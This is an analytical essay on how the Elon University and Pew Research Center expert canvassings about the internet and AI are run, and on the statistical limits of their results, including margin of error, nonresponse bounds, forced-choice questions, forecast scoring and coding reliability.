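# How the Elon University and Pew Research Center expert canvassings work

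## How a canvassing is run and what its authors say it cannot show

In the Elon University canvassings, researchers ask technologists, scholars, business people and policy people what digital technology will do to society. Researchers at Elon, which is in North Carolina, have run them since 2004, at first about the internet and lately about artificial intelligence (AI). In a typical round, respondents choose among a few fixed answers and then explain their choice in their own words. The researchers publish the percentages with a long selection of the explanations. They call each round a canvassing to distinguish it from a representative survey, because the respondents are mostly people the researchers thought to invite and who chose to reply.

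Janna Anderson, a professor of communications at Elon, and Lee Rainie have led the series from the start. Rainie spent 24 years as director of internet research at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization that runs opinion polls. Pew and Elon ran the canvassings jointly until 2023, when Elon began to rebuild its side of the project as the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Elon hired Rainie that year to direct the center, according to the university's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings*. Anderson and Rainie continued to write the reports, which no longer carried Pew's name.

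### From old predictions to new ones

The project began as historical research. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Rainie proposed to Elon in mid-2001 that they do for the internet what the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone. For the 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, Pool and his students had gone through official documents, speeches and marketing literature from around 1900 to see how experts of the day thought the telephone would affect American life.

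Book and Frontani carried out Elon's small trial run with a grant from Pew. *Forecasting the Internet* catalogued 244 predictions printed between 1993 and 1995 in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and elsewhere. It also cited a finding from the forecasting literature that high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed. Book and Frontani replied that high school seniors don't get their predictions published, and that published predictions can spur the people who are able to build the technology. On this view, such predictions are worth collecting even if the people who made them are no better at forecasting than anyone else.

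In the spring of 2003 Anderson led a research class through the same exercise on a larger scale. The students set out to find comments made by 400 experts from 1990 to 1995 and ended up with more than 4,200 predictive statements by 1,000 people, which they logged and sorted in a public database. In 2004 the organizers decided to send most of these people a questionnaire asking what they now expected. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, they reasoned that experts who had been so thoughtful in the early 1990s would probably be as insightful about the years ahead. They based this on the quality of the old comments, not on a count of how many had come true.

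The 2004 questionnaire had 24 questions, and 1,286 people answered it. Respondents could agree with, disagree with or challenge each prediction, then comment on it. The organizers wrote the predictions to provoke, often combining two ideas in one. One prediction was that internet use would greatly enlarge people's social networks by 2014 and so enhance trust in society. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports that 39% agreed, 20% disagreed and 27% challenged it, the highest share of challenges for any of the 14 predictions. In their comments, many respondents accepted that networks would grow but rejected the claim about trust. The percentages alone could not have shown this, and the organizers have said from the beginning that the written answers are the most interesting product of the exercise. Later rounds changed the form of the fixed question (in 2009-10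 respondents had to choose between opposite futures presented as "tension pairs") but still asked for an explanation.

### The 2018 canvassing, from invitation to report

The tenth canvassing, on AI and the future of humans, included all the standard steps and ran online from July 4 to August 6, 2018. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), the two organizations invited "more than 10,000 experts and members of the interested public", and 985 people answered at least one question.

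The organizers had built up the invitation list over the years from the 1990-1995 database and people they had identified for earlier rounds, and for 2018 they added others with a proven interest in AI. The invitees included researchers, developers and business leaders from universities such as Oxford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They also included people active in bodies that run or study the internet, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards. Others were government professionals at the US National Science Foundation, the US military and the European Union, members of think tanks, graduate students who had published on the subject, and campaigners at groups like the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The organizers chose the invitees themselves rather than drawing them at random, so anyone they had not identified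 could take part only if an invitee passed the link on.

The organizers encouraged invitees to share the link with anyone they thought would be interested. Pew reported a small "snowball" effect, meaning that a small percentage of invitees brought in other respondents. Nobody published a count of the people who joined this way.

Respondents first read a short preamble saying that analysts expected people to depend even more on networked AI, and that some observers foresaw mostly positive results and others widespread difficulties. They then had to say which of two outcomes was more likely by 2030. In one, AI would enhance human capacities and empower people, so that most people would be better off, most of the time, than in 2018. In the other, AI would lessen human autonomy and agency so much that most people would not be better off.

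Both options tie a claim about human powers to a claim about welfare, and many reasonable forecasts fit neither. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, was confident that AI would both enhance people's abilities and diminish their autonomy, and said that whether they would be better off was a separate question. Neither option clearly suited someone who expected AI to change little by 2030. In Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), the archive of unsigned answers, a professor of information science explained that they chose "not better off" because AI would have minimal impact on most people. The percentage for that option includes both this answer and those of people who feared mass surveillance and permanent unemployment.

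After the fixed choice, the organizers asked respondents to explain their answer and describe how people and machines would work together in 2030, perhaps with an example from the workplace, family life, health care or education. They also asked respondents to name a hope or a fear and say what actions might secure the best future. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) grouped the answers under concerns, suggested solutions and expectations for life in 2030, with work, health care and education prominent among the expectations. These headings closely match the prompt. When respondents discuss medicine and schooling at length, they are partly raising what was already on their minds and partly following the organizers' suggestions, and the published material gives no way to separate the two.

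About half of the respondents chose to remain anonymous. The organizers let them describe their background instead, so the report quotes "a professor of AI at a university in Italy" alongside named computer scientists. Some people answered only the fixed-choice question. Only 519 people, about half of the group, answered the questions about themselves. Of these, 70% were in North America, 33% described themselves as professors or teachers, 17% as research scientists, 13% as futurists or consultants and 8% as technology developers or administrators.

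Anderson and colleagues published the report on December 10, 2018. They sorted the essays into themes, a method called qualitative coding, and listed five main concerns, from the loss of individual control to autonomous weapons and cybercrime. They quoted respondents at length after light editing for style. Elon also put complete sets of the signed and unsigned answers online, some of them longer than the versions in the report, so a reader who suspects that the authors picked the most quotable fears can read the rest.

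The main result was that 63% of respondents expected most people to be better off in 2030 and 37% did not. The authors described the 63% as "hopeful" of this, which is imprecise because respondents had said what they thought most likely.

The 63% and 37% almost certainly describe the 954 people who picked a side, about 601 of them on the hopeful side and 353 on the other. The organizers report that 985 people answered at least one question, 979 answered the AI question, and 25 selected neither option. Because 979 and 25 add up to 1,004, more than the whole group, at least 19 of the 25 must be among the 979, and presumably all of them are. The two percentages already add up to 100%, which leaves no room for those 25.

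### Nineteen canvassings, fifty-two reports

In summer 2018, the organizers asked respondents about AI and about the fiftieth anniversary of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Elon University's *Survey X, 2018-2019* lists three reports from that round: one on AI, one on the next 50 years of digital life, and one on how historians would judge the internet. Elon credits the 2012 and 2014 canvassings with eight reports each, while the first three rounds produced one each.

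One canvassing can produce several reports, so the numbering confuses people, sometimes including the organizers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) described its study of AI and human resilience as the 52nd report in the series, 49 of them joint work with Pew. The center's methodology page for the same study, *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, calls it the "52nd canvassing". That must be a mistake, because Elon counted the fall 2023 round as the seventeenth and only two rounds of expert questions have followed, one in the winter of 2024-25 and one a year later, which makes the latest the nineteenth. The difference between reports and canvassings matters to anyone who treats the series as repeated evidence. Three reports from 2018 and 2019 that show experts worried about the same things should count as one piece of evidence, because the same people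 filled in the same questionnaire.

### The disclaimer

Fox and colleagues included a warning in the first report that has hardly changed in substance in two decades. The sample is not random, so nobody can compute a margin of error, and the results are "not projectable to any population" other than the people who answered. For a round before 2018 with 1,021 respondents, Pew Research Center added the word "opt-in", meaning that respondents chose whether to take part. In 2018 Pew used the label "nonscientific canvassing" and repeated the point about projection.

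This warning is easily lost when the results are publicized. Elon University's *Elon’s Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study* opened with "Experts say" and reached the caveat in the third paragraph. Journalists went further by describing the respondents as AI experts. The opening line of The Hill's *Pew study* attributed the optimistic view to a majority of AI experts. In *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, Kelleher (2018) told *Fortune* readers that more than a third of AI experts feared people would be worse off. The canvassing had asked only whether people would be better off or not, without asking whether they would be worse off. The invitation also went to the interested public, and the published breakdown of respondents has no category for AI.

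The authors refuse to give a margin of error because it measures how much a result would vary if a random draw were repeated, so it can't be calculated without one. Suppose a pollster has a list of 10,000 people, draws 954 of them at random, and gets an answer from every one. Each person on the list had the same known chance of selection, a little under one in ten, so the pollster can work out how much the result would vary over many draws. For a result of 63%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way in 19 draws out of 20.

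The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) defines a probability sample as one drawn from a known frame, a list of everyone in the population under study, with a known, non-zero chance of selection. A canvassing lacks both. No list of all the world's technology experts exists, and the organizers chose whom to invite by judgment. The 2018 response rate of about one in ten does not supply the missing chance of selection, despite its resemblance to the pollster's one in ten, because it is only an average. A retired internet pioneer with strong views on surveillance may have been nearly certain to reply and a busy engineer at Amazon nearly certain not to, and nobody knows either person's chance.

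The standard formula gives a margin of error of three points for a result of 63% from 954 respondents. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk to AAPOR's national conference, quoted the association's position that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample is misleading. The organizers do not report one for their canvassings. In 2023 they paired a canvassing with an opinion poll of the American public. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) used a panel for the poll whose members the polling company Ipsos had first picked by randomly selecting telephone numbers and home addresses.

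### What the silent invitees could have thought

The "not projectable" caveat is a substantial limitation, even if the population of interest is only the invitation list rather than the world's experts. The list is the smallest population that could be of interest. If it held exactly 10,000 people and every respondent came from it, what share of the invitees expected most people to be better off by 2030?

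About 601 of them said so. About 353 said the opposite. The remaining 9,046 either never replied or picked neither side. If none of those 9,046 shared the hopeful view, its share of the list is 601 in 10,000, or 6%. If all of them shared it, only the 353 are left on the other side and the share is about 96%. In symbols, with *r* for the share of the list that answered, *p* for the hopeful share among those who answered and *q* for the unknown hopeful share among the rest, the true figure is

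*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

and since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the result can be anything from *rp* to *rp* + (1 − *r*). Here *r* is 0.0954 and *p* is 0.63. The width of the interval is 1 − *r*, about 90 points, and it depends on the response rate alone. Inviting ten times as many people and hearing from ten times as many would not narrow it by a single point.

Neither extreme is believable, because nobody thinks the nine thousand technologists who didn't reply all held the same view. But if fewer than about 49% of them were hopeful, some 14 points below the 63% among people who replied, then most of the people invited were not hopeful. Those who didn't reply might have been less hopeful, since people who built careers on the internet may be keener to answer questionnaires about its future, or more hopeful, since people who worry about AI may be keener to write an essay about it.

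The usual corrections do not solve this problem. Pollsters often weight answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the group matches the population in age or occupation, or they fill in missing answers from those of similar people. Dominitz and Manski, in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), treat the same problem in election polls and call both methods useless when the pollster knows nothing about how nonrespondents would have answered. Narrowing the interval requires outside knowledge that limits *q*. If there were good grounds to believe that the nonrespondents were within 20 points of the respondents, the share for the whole list would lie between about 45% and 81%. That interval is much narrower, but hopeful people could still be a minority. One way to get such evidence would be to follow up with a few hundred randomly chosen nonrespondents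 until they answered, but Pew described no such step in 2018.

Even this modest calculation assumes that every respondent came from the list, and forwarding breaks that assumption. Pew said that a small percentage of invitees invited others. If that was 1%, or 100 people, and each brought in one colleague who answered, more than a tenth of the 954 respondents were never on the list. If all 100 newcomers were hopeful, the list contains only 501 known optimists and the lower limit drops to 5%. If none of them were, the upper limit rises to between 97% and 98%. These shifts are small compared with an interval that was already enormous. The more serious problem is that forwarding leaves the population undefined. The 10,000 were a definite group of people with email addresses, but nobody can list the people who saw a forwarded link and ignored it. For the round with 1,021 respondents, the organizers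 recruited through Twitter and Facebook as well as by email, and for the 2008 report they reached people through the mailing lists of professional societies. The calculation can't be done for those rounds because there is no figure to replace the 10,000.

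## The 2009-10 canvassing: choosing between opposite futures, and checking the answers in 2020

For the fourth canvassing, Anderson and Rainie wrote ten tension pairs, each with two short scenarios for the year 2020, and asked respondents to pick the likelier one. The questionnaire was online from December 2, 2009 to January 11, 2010, and 895 people answered it. Because the scenarios were set in a specific year, the organizers later checked the answers, as they did for three other rounds.

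### The ten pairs

Ismael Peña-López, a lecturer at the Open University of Catalonia who took part, posted all ten pairs with his answers in ICTlogy's *PEW*. Two of them concerned the mind: whether the internet would improve intelligence, and whether it would improve reading and writing. Two concerned social life: whether the internet would be good for the respondent's own relationships, and whether young people would go on sharing personal information as they aged. The rest asked whether:

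- online cooperation would make institutions more responsive
- people could still be anonymous online
- software would move from the PC to internet-based applications
- the "semantic web", a plan to make web content intelligible to machines, would matter to ordinary users
- anyone could foresee the popular gadgets of 2020
- intermediaries would gain control over the flow of information

The pair of opposite futures on intelligence came from a debate in *The Atlantic*. In 2008 the technology writer Nicholas Carr argued in "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" that searching and skimming online were wearing down his ability to concentrate. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, replied a year later that people were getting better at finding meaning in confusion and solving new problems. Both men took part in the canvassing.

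The first option was that by 2020 internet use "has enhanced human intelligence" and that people with unprecedented access to information "become smarter and make better choices". It ended, "Nicholas Carr was wrong: Google does not make us stupid." The second was that internet use "has not enhanced human intelligence" and "could even be lowering the IQs" of most heavy users. It ended, "Nicholas Carr was right: Google makes us stupid."

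Anyone who picked the first option endorsed at least four claims: people are more intelligent, access to information is the reason, they make better decisions, and Carr was wrong. The second option starts by requiring only that intelligence has not risen, but ends with a much stronger claim. A person who expected no effect would agree with the opening of the second option and the ending of the first. Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, took roughly this position in Anderson and Rainie's February 2010 report, writing that Google makes people stupid no more than a library does, and that it doesn't automatically make them smarter either.

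Even Carr qualified his agreement with the option that bore his name, in which the organizers had mentioned IQ. He felt "compelled to agree with myself", but added that average IQ scores would not be the only measure of the change. He expected people to lose depth of thought as they moved from a contemplative kind of intelligence to a utilitarian one.

### For and against forcing a choice

The organizers told respondents in advance that "it is likely you will struggle with most or all of the choices". According to Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (2010), they hoped the struggle would inspire people to write. In Elon University's *The 2010 Survey*, they wrote that the fixed choices "yielded questionable quantitative numbers" because respondents often said they had been forced to choose.

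There is a reasonable case for forcing the choice anyway. Respondents who must choose between two bad options have to say what is wrong with them, which they would have little need to do if they could tick "both" or "it depends". Alex Halavais, then vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, called the Google question flawed and used his objection to forecast that finding information quickly would replace remembering it as the measure of intelligence. Peña-López found choosing "always difficult" and wrote several paragraphs on most of the pairs.

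Making respondents choose between opposite futures makes the percentages harder to interpret. Andreas Kluth, a writer at *The Economist*, was asked whether the internet would be mostly a positive or mostly a negative force in his friendships, marriage and other relationships. He answered that the question "presents a false dichotomy", because technology has no long-term effect on human relationships. He said new tools make some kinds of contact easier and upset the previous generation's etiquette, which then adapts. But he had to choose, and he picked "positive". The 85% of respondents counted as expecting the internet to be good for their relationships therefore include Kluth, who expected it to make no lasting difference.

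Other votes have similar problems. Some of the 61% who expected few restrictions on information online said in their comments that this was a hope rather than an expectation. On the reading and writing pair, the media scholar Clay Shirky expected long fiction to suffer and the visual display of data to flourish. He complained that an up-or-down question revealed more about who was answering than about the future. The 2004 questionnaire was better for such respondents because they could "challenge" a prediction, as 27% did in one case. If 27% would also have challenged the Google pair, and all of them chose the majority side when they had to choose, real support for the first option would be 49% instead of 76%. Nobody knows how many would have challenged it, because the tension pairs only let people skip the question or object in the essay. Pew Research Center (2010) reported that only 2%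 skipped the Google pair, though 12% made no choice on the semantic web.

A commentator in MediaPost's *Internet Good, Pew Finds* had a different objection to the 85%. The result was hardly surprising, the commentator thought, because many of the respondents were deeply involved in the internet for business, advocacy or punditry. Anderson and Rainie (2010) themselves described the group as "largely pro-technology" in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*. The objection is especially strong for this pair of statements because they were about "my social world". Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, may be entirely right that the internet has been good for his social life, but that is very weak evidence about anyone else's. Still, deep involvement does not determine a respondent's answer, since MediaPost's list of deeply involved respondents also included Carr.

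The organizers had doubts about the numbers but still put them first. The first finding in Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV* (2010) is that "76% of these experts" agreed that the internet would enhance intelligence, and CircleID's *Survey Says Internet Won’t Make Us Stupid* repeated the line word for word.

### Why the same question has two results

Elon's 2020 look-back gives the share who chose the optimistic option on the Google question as 81%. That figure is correct for the 371 longtime experts who had regularly taken part in the canvassings, and 76% is correct for all 895 respondents. The organizers published both sets of results, and Anderson and Rainie remarked that there was "not great variance" between them.

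But the 371 longtime experts are also counted among the 895 respondents, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were. About 301 of the longtime experts (81%) chose the optimistic option, as did about 680 of all respondents (76%). That leaves about 379 of the other 524 people, or 72%, so the longtime experts were nine points more optimistic than everyone else, not five. On reading and writing, the same subtraction gives a gap of about seven points (69% against 62%). On institutions, 71% of the longtime experts expected improvement, compared with about 73% of the others.

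So the broad result of each of these votes is the same in both groups, but that doesn't make either group typical of technologists in general. Many of the 524 came to the survey through other experts, Pew's mailing list or some other connection with the project. People who move in the same circles and read the same magazines may well agree for that reason. Anderson and Rainie found it "striking" that the views of less celebrated respondents paralleled those of the famous ones, and seem to have taken this as a credit to the former. It could equally mean that fame and long experience made little difference to the answers, in which case it is unclear why the headline should call the respondents "experts".

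### The look-back of December 2020

In Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), Anderson and Rainie, joined by Emily Vogels, a research associate at Pew, revisited forecasts from the canvassings of 2005-06, 2007-08, 2009-10 and 2011. Those four questionnaires contained 33 questions about 2020. They covered nine of the questions under eight topics, combining virtual and augmented reality, and gave no reason for the selection. They left out the question of whether most people would do their work in internet-based applications by 2020, which would have been easier to check than whether people had become more intelligent.

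For each topic, they summarized the vote, described some later developments and interviewed a respondent who had commented at the time. They interviewed two respondents, Carr and Cascio, about intelligence, for a total of nine interviews.

| Scenario for 2020 | Canvassing | Vote | Outcome as described in the look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009-10 | 81% agreed | Complex, with research on both sides |
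| Institutions are significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009-10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |
| Social tolerance has advanced, largely thanks to the internet | 2007-08 | 56% disagreed | Hate groups and polarization online |
| Knowledge workers have willingly merged work and personal time, and benefit from it | 2007-08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007-08 | 55% agreed | Not yet |
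| Virtual reality raises productivity but causes serious addiction | 2005-06 | 56% agreed | Not quite, or not as expected |
| Mobile communication is available to anyone anywhere at extremely low cost | 2005-06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, very uneven prices |
| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 2005-06 | 57% disagreed | Doubters "somewhat accurate" |
| Technology firms face penalties if they help authoritarian governments block protesters | 2011 | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite scenario |

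In this document, "experts" sometimes means the 371 longtime experts and sometimes all 895 respondents. The 81% for intelligence comes from the longtime experts, and the 72% for institutions comes from all respondents. Two of the questions are also dated inconsistently, so the table uses the dates from the document's detailed accounts.

By the authors' own descriptions, the majority did well on three of the nine scenarios (tolerance, work and the English language) and badly on three (the two on virtual worlds and the one on technology firms). The remaining three are unresolved. The table therefore does not support Rainie's claim, in Elon University's press release *Digital Life 2020* (2020), that most of the predictions had been "striking in their accuracy". On tolerance and English, the majority was right to reject a scenario with several conditions, which is easier than predicting what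 will happen. And if the 56% who doubted that tolerance would advance were right, a large minority of the respondents were wrong.

Some of the credit is also generous. The work scenario described people who had "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and personal time and were better off for it. Vogels and her colleagues counted this as fulfilled because the COVID-19 pandemic sent many Americans home to work. That change was largely involuntary, and they did not examine whether people were better off. The tolerance scenario named measurable outcomes, such as violence and hate crimes, but the look-back gives no figures for how these had changed since 2008. It gives a count of more than 1,000 American hate groups in early 2019, without an earlier number for comparison.

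Whether the forecast about mobile access came true depends on how literally it is read. About 93% of the world's population had 3G coverage or better by 2020, a remarkable change from 2005 that supports the spirit of the forecast. But the forecast was for access by *anyone anywhere* at *extremely low cost*, and read literally, it failed. In 2019 only 53.6% of people used the internet at all, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe against $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On institutions, according to the 2020 check, government responsiveness had risen in most countries, while most Americans doubted that their representatives were responsive. Those findings could support either side, since nobody had defined "significantly more" responsive in 2010.

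Rainie may have been thinking of what people wrote rather than how they voted. But hundreds of essays will always contain some that look prescient ten years later, and the authors already knew the outcome when they chose whom to quote. Even the predictions they quoted could be partly wrong. They credited Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, with having anticipated the implications of mobile connectivity well. He had predicted that the mobile internet would dominate, but also that by 2020 most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second, anywhere and at any time, which was far faster than that year's 4G networks delivered.

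The people who ran the canvassings thus also selected and judged the forecasts, with no scoring rule fixed beforehand. But they did publish an admission from Cascio that counts against Rainie's verdict. Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the key story of the 2010s. He and his colleagues had seen the internet as a technology of the mind, and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. He said the internet certainly seemed to be making people angry, whether or not Google was making them stupid.

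The tension pair had the same flaw, since both options were about intelligence. No split of the votes could have shown that emotion would matter more. At least one respondent expected this. Larry Press of California State University, Dominguez Hills, wrote in the 2009-10 canvassing that he suspected emotional and personality changes would be more marked than changes in intelligence. His remark is probably the best argument for the organizers' view that the essays are worth more than the votes, but it also illustrates the essays' limits as forecasts. It was one sentence among hundreds of comments, and readers in 2010 had no way to know that it was the one to take seriously. The 2020 look-back does not mention it.

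### Why 56% agreement is not a 56% probability

In the vote on mobile access, 56% of respondents agreed with the prediction that cheap worldwide coverage would arrive by 2020. That share is not an estimate of the prediction's probability. If every respondent had thought the chance was 60%, all of them would have agreed, and the result would have been 100%.

Two groups can both split 56 to 44, and so produce the same headline percentage, while holding very different beliefs. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, the 56 who agree with a prediction each put its chance of coming true at 55%, and the 44 who disagree each put it at 5%. The average is 33%. If the 56 in a second group each put the chance at 95% and the 44 each put it at 45%, the average is 73%.

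The difference matters as soon as someone tries to score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
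|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Second group | 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| The vote, misread as a probability | 56% | 0.19 | 0.31 |

If coverage arrives, the second group made an excellent forecast and the first a poor one, but the vote doesn't show who belongs to which group.

Tension pairs are even harder to interpret, because the two options may not cover everything that could happen. A respondent who gave one scenario a 30% chance and the other 20%, and expected something else altogether, would still be right to choose the first. This may have happened with the question about technology firms. In 2011, 51% chose one scenario and 34% the other, and the look-back concluded that neither had come true.

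In the 2020 interviews, the organizers eventually asked several respondents, "How confident were you in your prediction?" Christine Boese, who had foreseen growing polarization, said she had been very confident. The internet pioneer David Clark said he had been pretty confident about local languages. Both already knew how things had turned out, so a numerical confidence rating recorded when they made their predictions would have been much more informative.

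### Other ways to ask experts

The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-20th century, addresses a different weakness of canvassings, which is that respondents answer in a single round and see each other's arguments only when the report comes out. Delphi organizers send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, return a summary of the answers and reasons without names attached, and ask the panelists whether they want to revise their views. They repeat this for several rounds. If Anderson and Rainie had run a Delphi, they could have sent Press's remark about emotion to the other 894 respondents and asked for their views, and Cascio might have changed his mind then instead of ten years later.

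Feedback has its own risks, since panelists may move toward the majority view just because it is the majority view, and a panel can converge on a mistake. A canvassing has only one round, which at least keeps the answers independent of one another and preserves the eccentric ones. Its aims are closest to those of the "policy Delphi", a variant that Murray Turoff introduced in 1970 to bring out competing views of a problem, but it lacks the exchange between participants that defines a Delphi.

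A Delphi also doesn't yield probabilities unless the organizers ask for them. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked for them in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and seven professional forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates of the chance that such a system would exist were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Because these forecasts have dates and probabilities, they can be scored. The 2030 forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if no such system exists by then and 0.64 if one does.

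It is hard to establish whether a digital mind exists because there is no agreed test for subjective experience. Asking for probabilities also doesn't prevent self-selection. Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, and, like Anderson and Rainie, they put particular emphasis on the written reasoning. The 2005-06 question on mobile access had the opposite problem, because coverage and prices are easy to look up but nobody had given a probability. The organizers could have asked a much duller question that was easy to score: what is the chance that at least 90% of the world's population will have 3G coverage by the end of 2020? Coverage did reach that level, so they would have learned which respondents to listen to next time.

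Outside assessments of the Elon-Pew series seem to be scarce. Researchers have scrutinized Delphi surveys more, for example in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*. The easily found judgments of the canvassings come from journalists, who mostly repeat the percentages, and from participants. One participant, writing for CNI, the Coalition for Networked Information, praised the "very thoughtful responses" in a later round. That praise may well be fair, but it isn't about accuracy, and the most detailed assessment of accuracy is still the organizers' own.

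## The 2013-14 canvassing on AI and jobs: sorting the essays and deciding who is an expert

In the sixth canvassing, which ran from November 25, 2013 to January 13, 2014, the organizers asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Smith, Anderson and Rainie (2014) reported in *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* that 1,896 people answered the question. Of these, 48% (about 910 people) said yes and 52% (about 986) said no.

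The vote did not measure how large an effect respondents expected. A respondent who thought machines would destroy 1,000 jobs and create 900 should have answered yes. Yet Smith and colleagues described the 48% as people who envisioned the displacement of "significant numbers" of workers. They described the 52% more carefully, as expecting a "neutral to positive" impact. Fortune's *Robots could soon be in your office and your bedroom* (2014) dropped "neutral" and reported that this group expected a net positive for the economy and the job market.

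The vote didn't record how confident respondents were, so the even split doesn't support the headline "Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job", which the robotics news site Robohub used when it reposted a Harvard Business Review article. One respondent, John Markoff, a science writer at *The New York Times*, did think the matter unknowable and complained that the organizers hadn't allowed the answer "too hard to predict". Smith and colleagues quoted him among the people who answered no.

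### From quotations to a heading

The organizers also asked respondents how far AI and robots would have disrupted white-collar and blue-collar jobs, and with what social consequences. Smith and colleagues boiled the replies down to five arguments for answering no:

- technology has always created jobs
- it opens new industries as it closes old ones
- some work needs human qualities such as empathy and judgment
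- the machines will not advance enough in a decade to matter much
- social, legal and regulatory structures will limit the damage

"AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs" lists only two arguments for answering yes, that displacement had already begun and would get much worse, and that inequality would grow sharply. It also lists several points on which the two sides agreed, such as that schools were failing to prepare people for future work.

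The first argument on the list has the heading "Throughout history, technology has been a job creator—not a job destroyer". Pew Research Center printed four quotations beneath it. Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google, wrote that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed, as the heading claims. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft observed that the number of jobs had kept pace with the world's population. The economist Michael Kende wrote that earlier waves of automation had raised productivity "without depressing employment", and Fred Baker of Cisco wrote that automation changes jobs but doesn't reduce them. Kende's and Baker's claims about the past are weaker than the heading, because they would be true even if technology had never added jobs on balance.

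A later chapter has sixteen more quotations in support of the argument from history, and they vary even more. Rob Atkinson, president of a technology policy think tank, argued that automation lowers prices, which raises demand and so creates jobs. Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also expected job creation to win but called the reason "uncertain". Daren Brabham, a communication scholar, pointed out that Americans were working harder and longer than ever, which concerns hours rather than the number of jobs. Bill St. Arnaud, a consultant, thought people had overhyped robots since the 1950s. His answer would fit at least as well under the argument that the technology would not advance enough.

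People who answered yes also considered the history. Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, said earlier revolutions were slower, which gave workers longer to retrain, and moved people from one kind of unskilled work to another. He said AI threatened skilled work as well. Mark Nall, a program manager at NASA, noted that farm machinery had eliminated farm jobs but created factory jobs making the machines. He expected AI to affect large parts of the economy at once. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to be a guide, and more examples from the industrial revolution won't settle it.

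The argument from history also has a problem with timing. An assistant professor at Radboud University, one of the sixteen, expected robots to displace jobs in the short run but not in the long run. The question's deadline was only about eleven years away, so someone with this view could reasonably have answered yes. The economist Arnold Kling, who did not take part but answered the questions on his blog, explained why the short run might matter. In *Experts Surveyed on the Future of Work*, he wrote that entrepreneurs discover new uses for workers by trial and error, so faster technological change may leave the economy out of adjustment more of the time and raise average unemployment.

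The sorting is loose in other places. Cerf went on to say that someone has to make and service all the new devices, a point that belongs to the second argument. Glenn Edens, a research director at PARC, appears under the heading about social and legal limits, but he warned that companies would put workers at risk if automation proved reliable and profitable. The report's opening summary also sorts the themes differently from the detailed findings. The summary lists relief from drudgery and human control over the future as reasons to be hopeful, and poor schooling as a reason to be concerned. In the detailed findings, all of these are points of agreement, according to the headings in Pew Research Center's web version. The summary also omits two of the five arguments for answering no.

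### What coding normally requires

Researchers who want to count themes in written answers usually start with a codebook, a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. At least two people then independently apply it to the same answers, and the researchers measure how often those people agree.

Pew did all this for a 2020 study of bogus answers in online polls. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* lists five categories of answer: blank, gibberish, don't know or refusal, responsive, and non sequitur. On a question about what elected leaders in Washington should get done, coders had to treat "none" as a refusal and "nothing" as a real answer. One senior researcher coded more than 360,000 answers, and a team of five checked a sample of 57,599. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2020), the checkers agreed with the first coder 94% of the time.

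A high rate of agreement can be misleading, especially for rare themes. Suppose two coders read 100 essays, looking for an argument that few people make. Each finds it in 10 essays, but only 5 of these are the same. The coders agree on those 5 and on the 85 where neither found anything, so their agreement is 90%. If each had marked 10 essays at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

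κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pew's 2020 team used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two coders, and got 0.85 overall. For the question "How would you say you are feeling today?" alpha was only 0.77, although the checkers agreed with the first coder 96% of the time.

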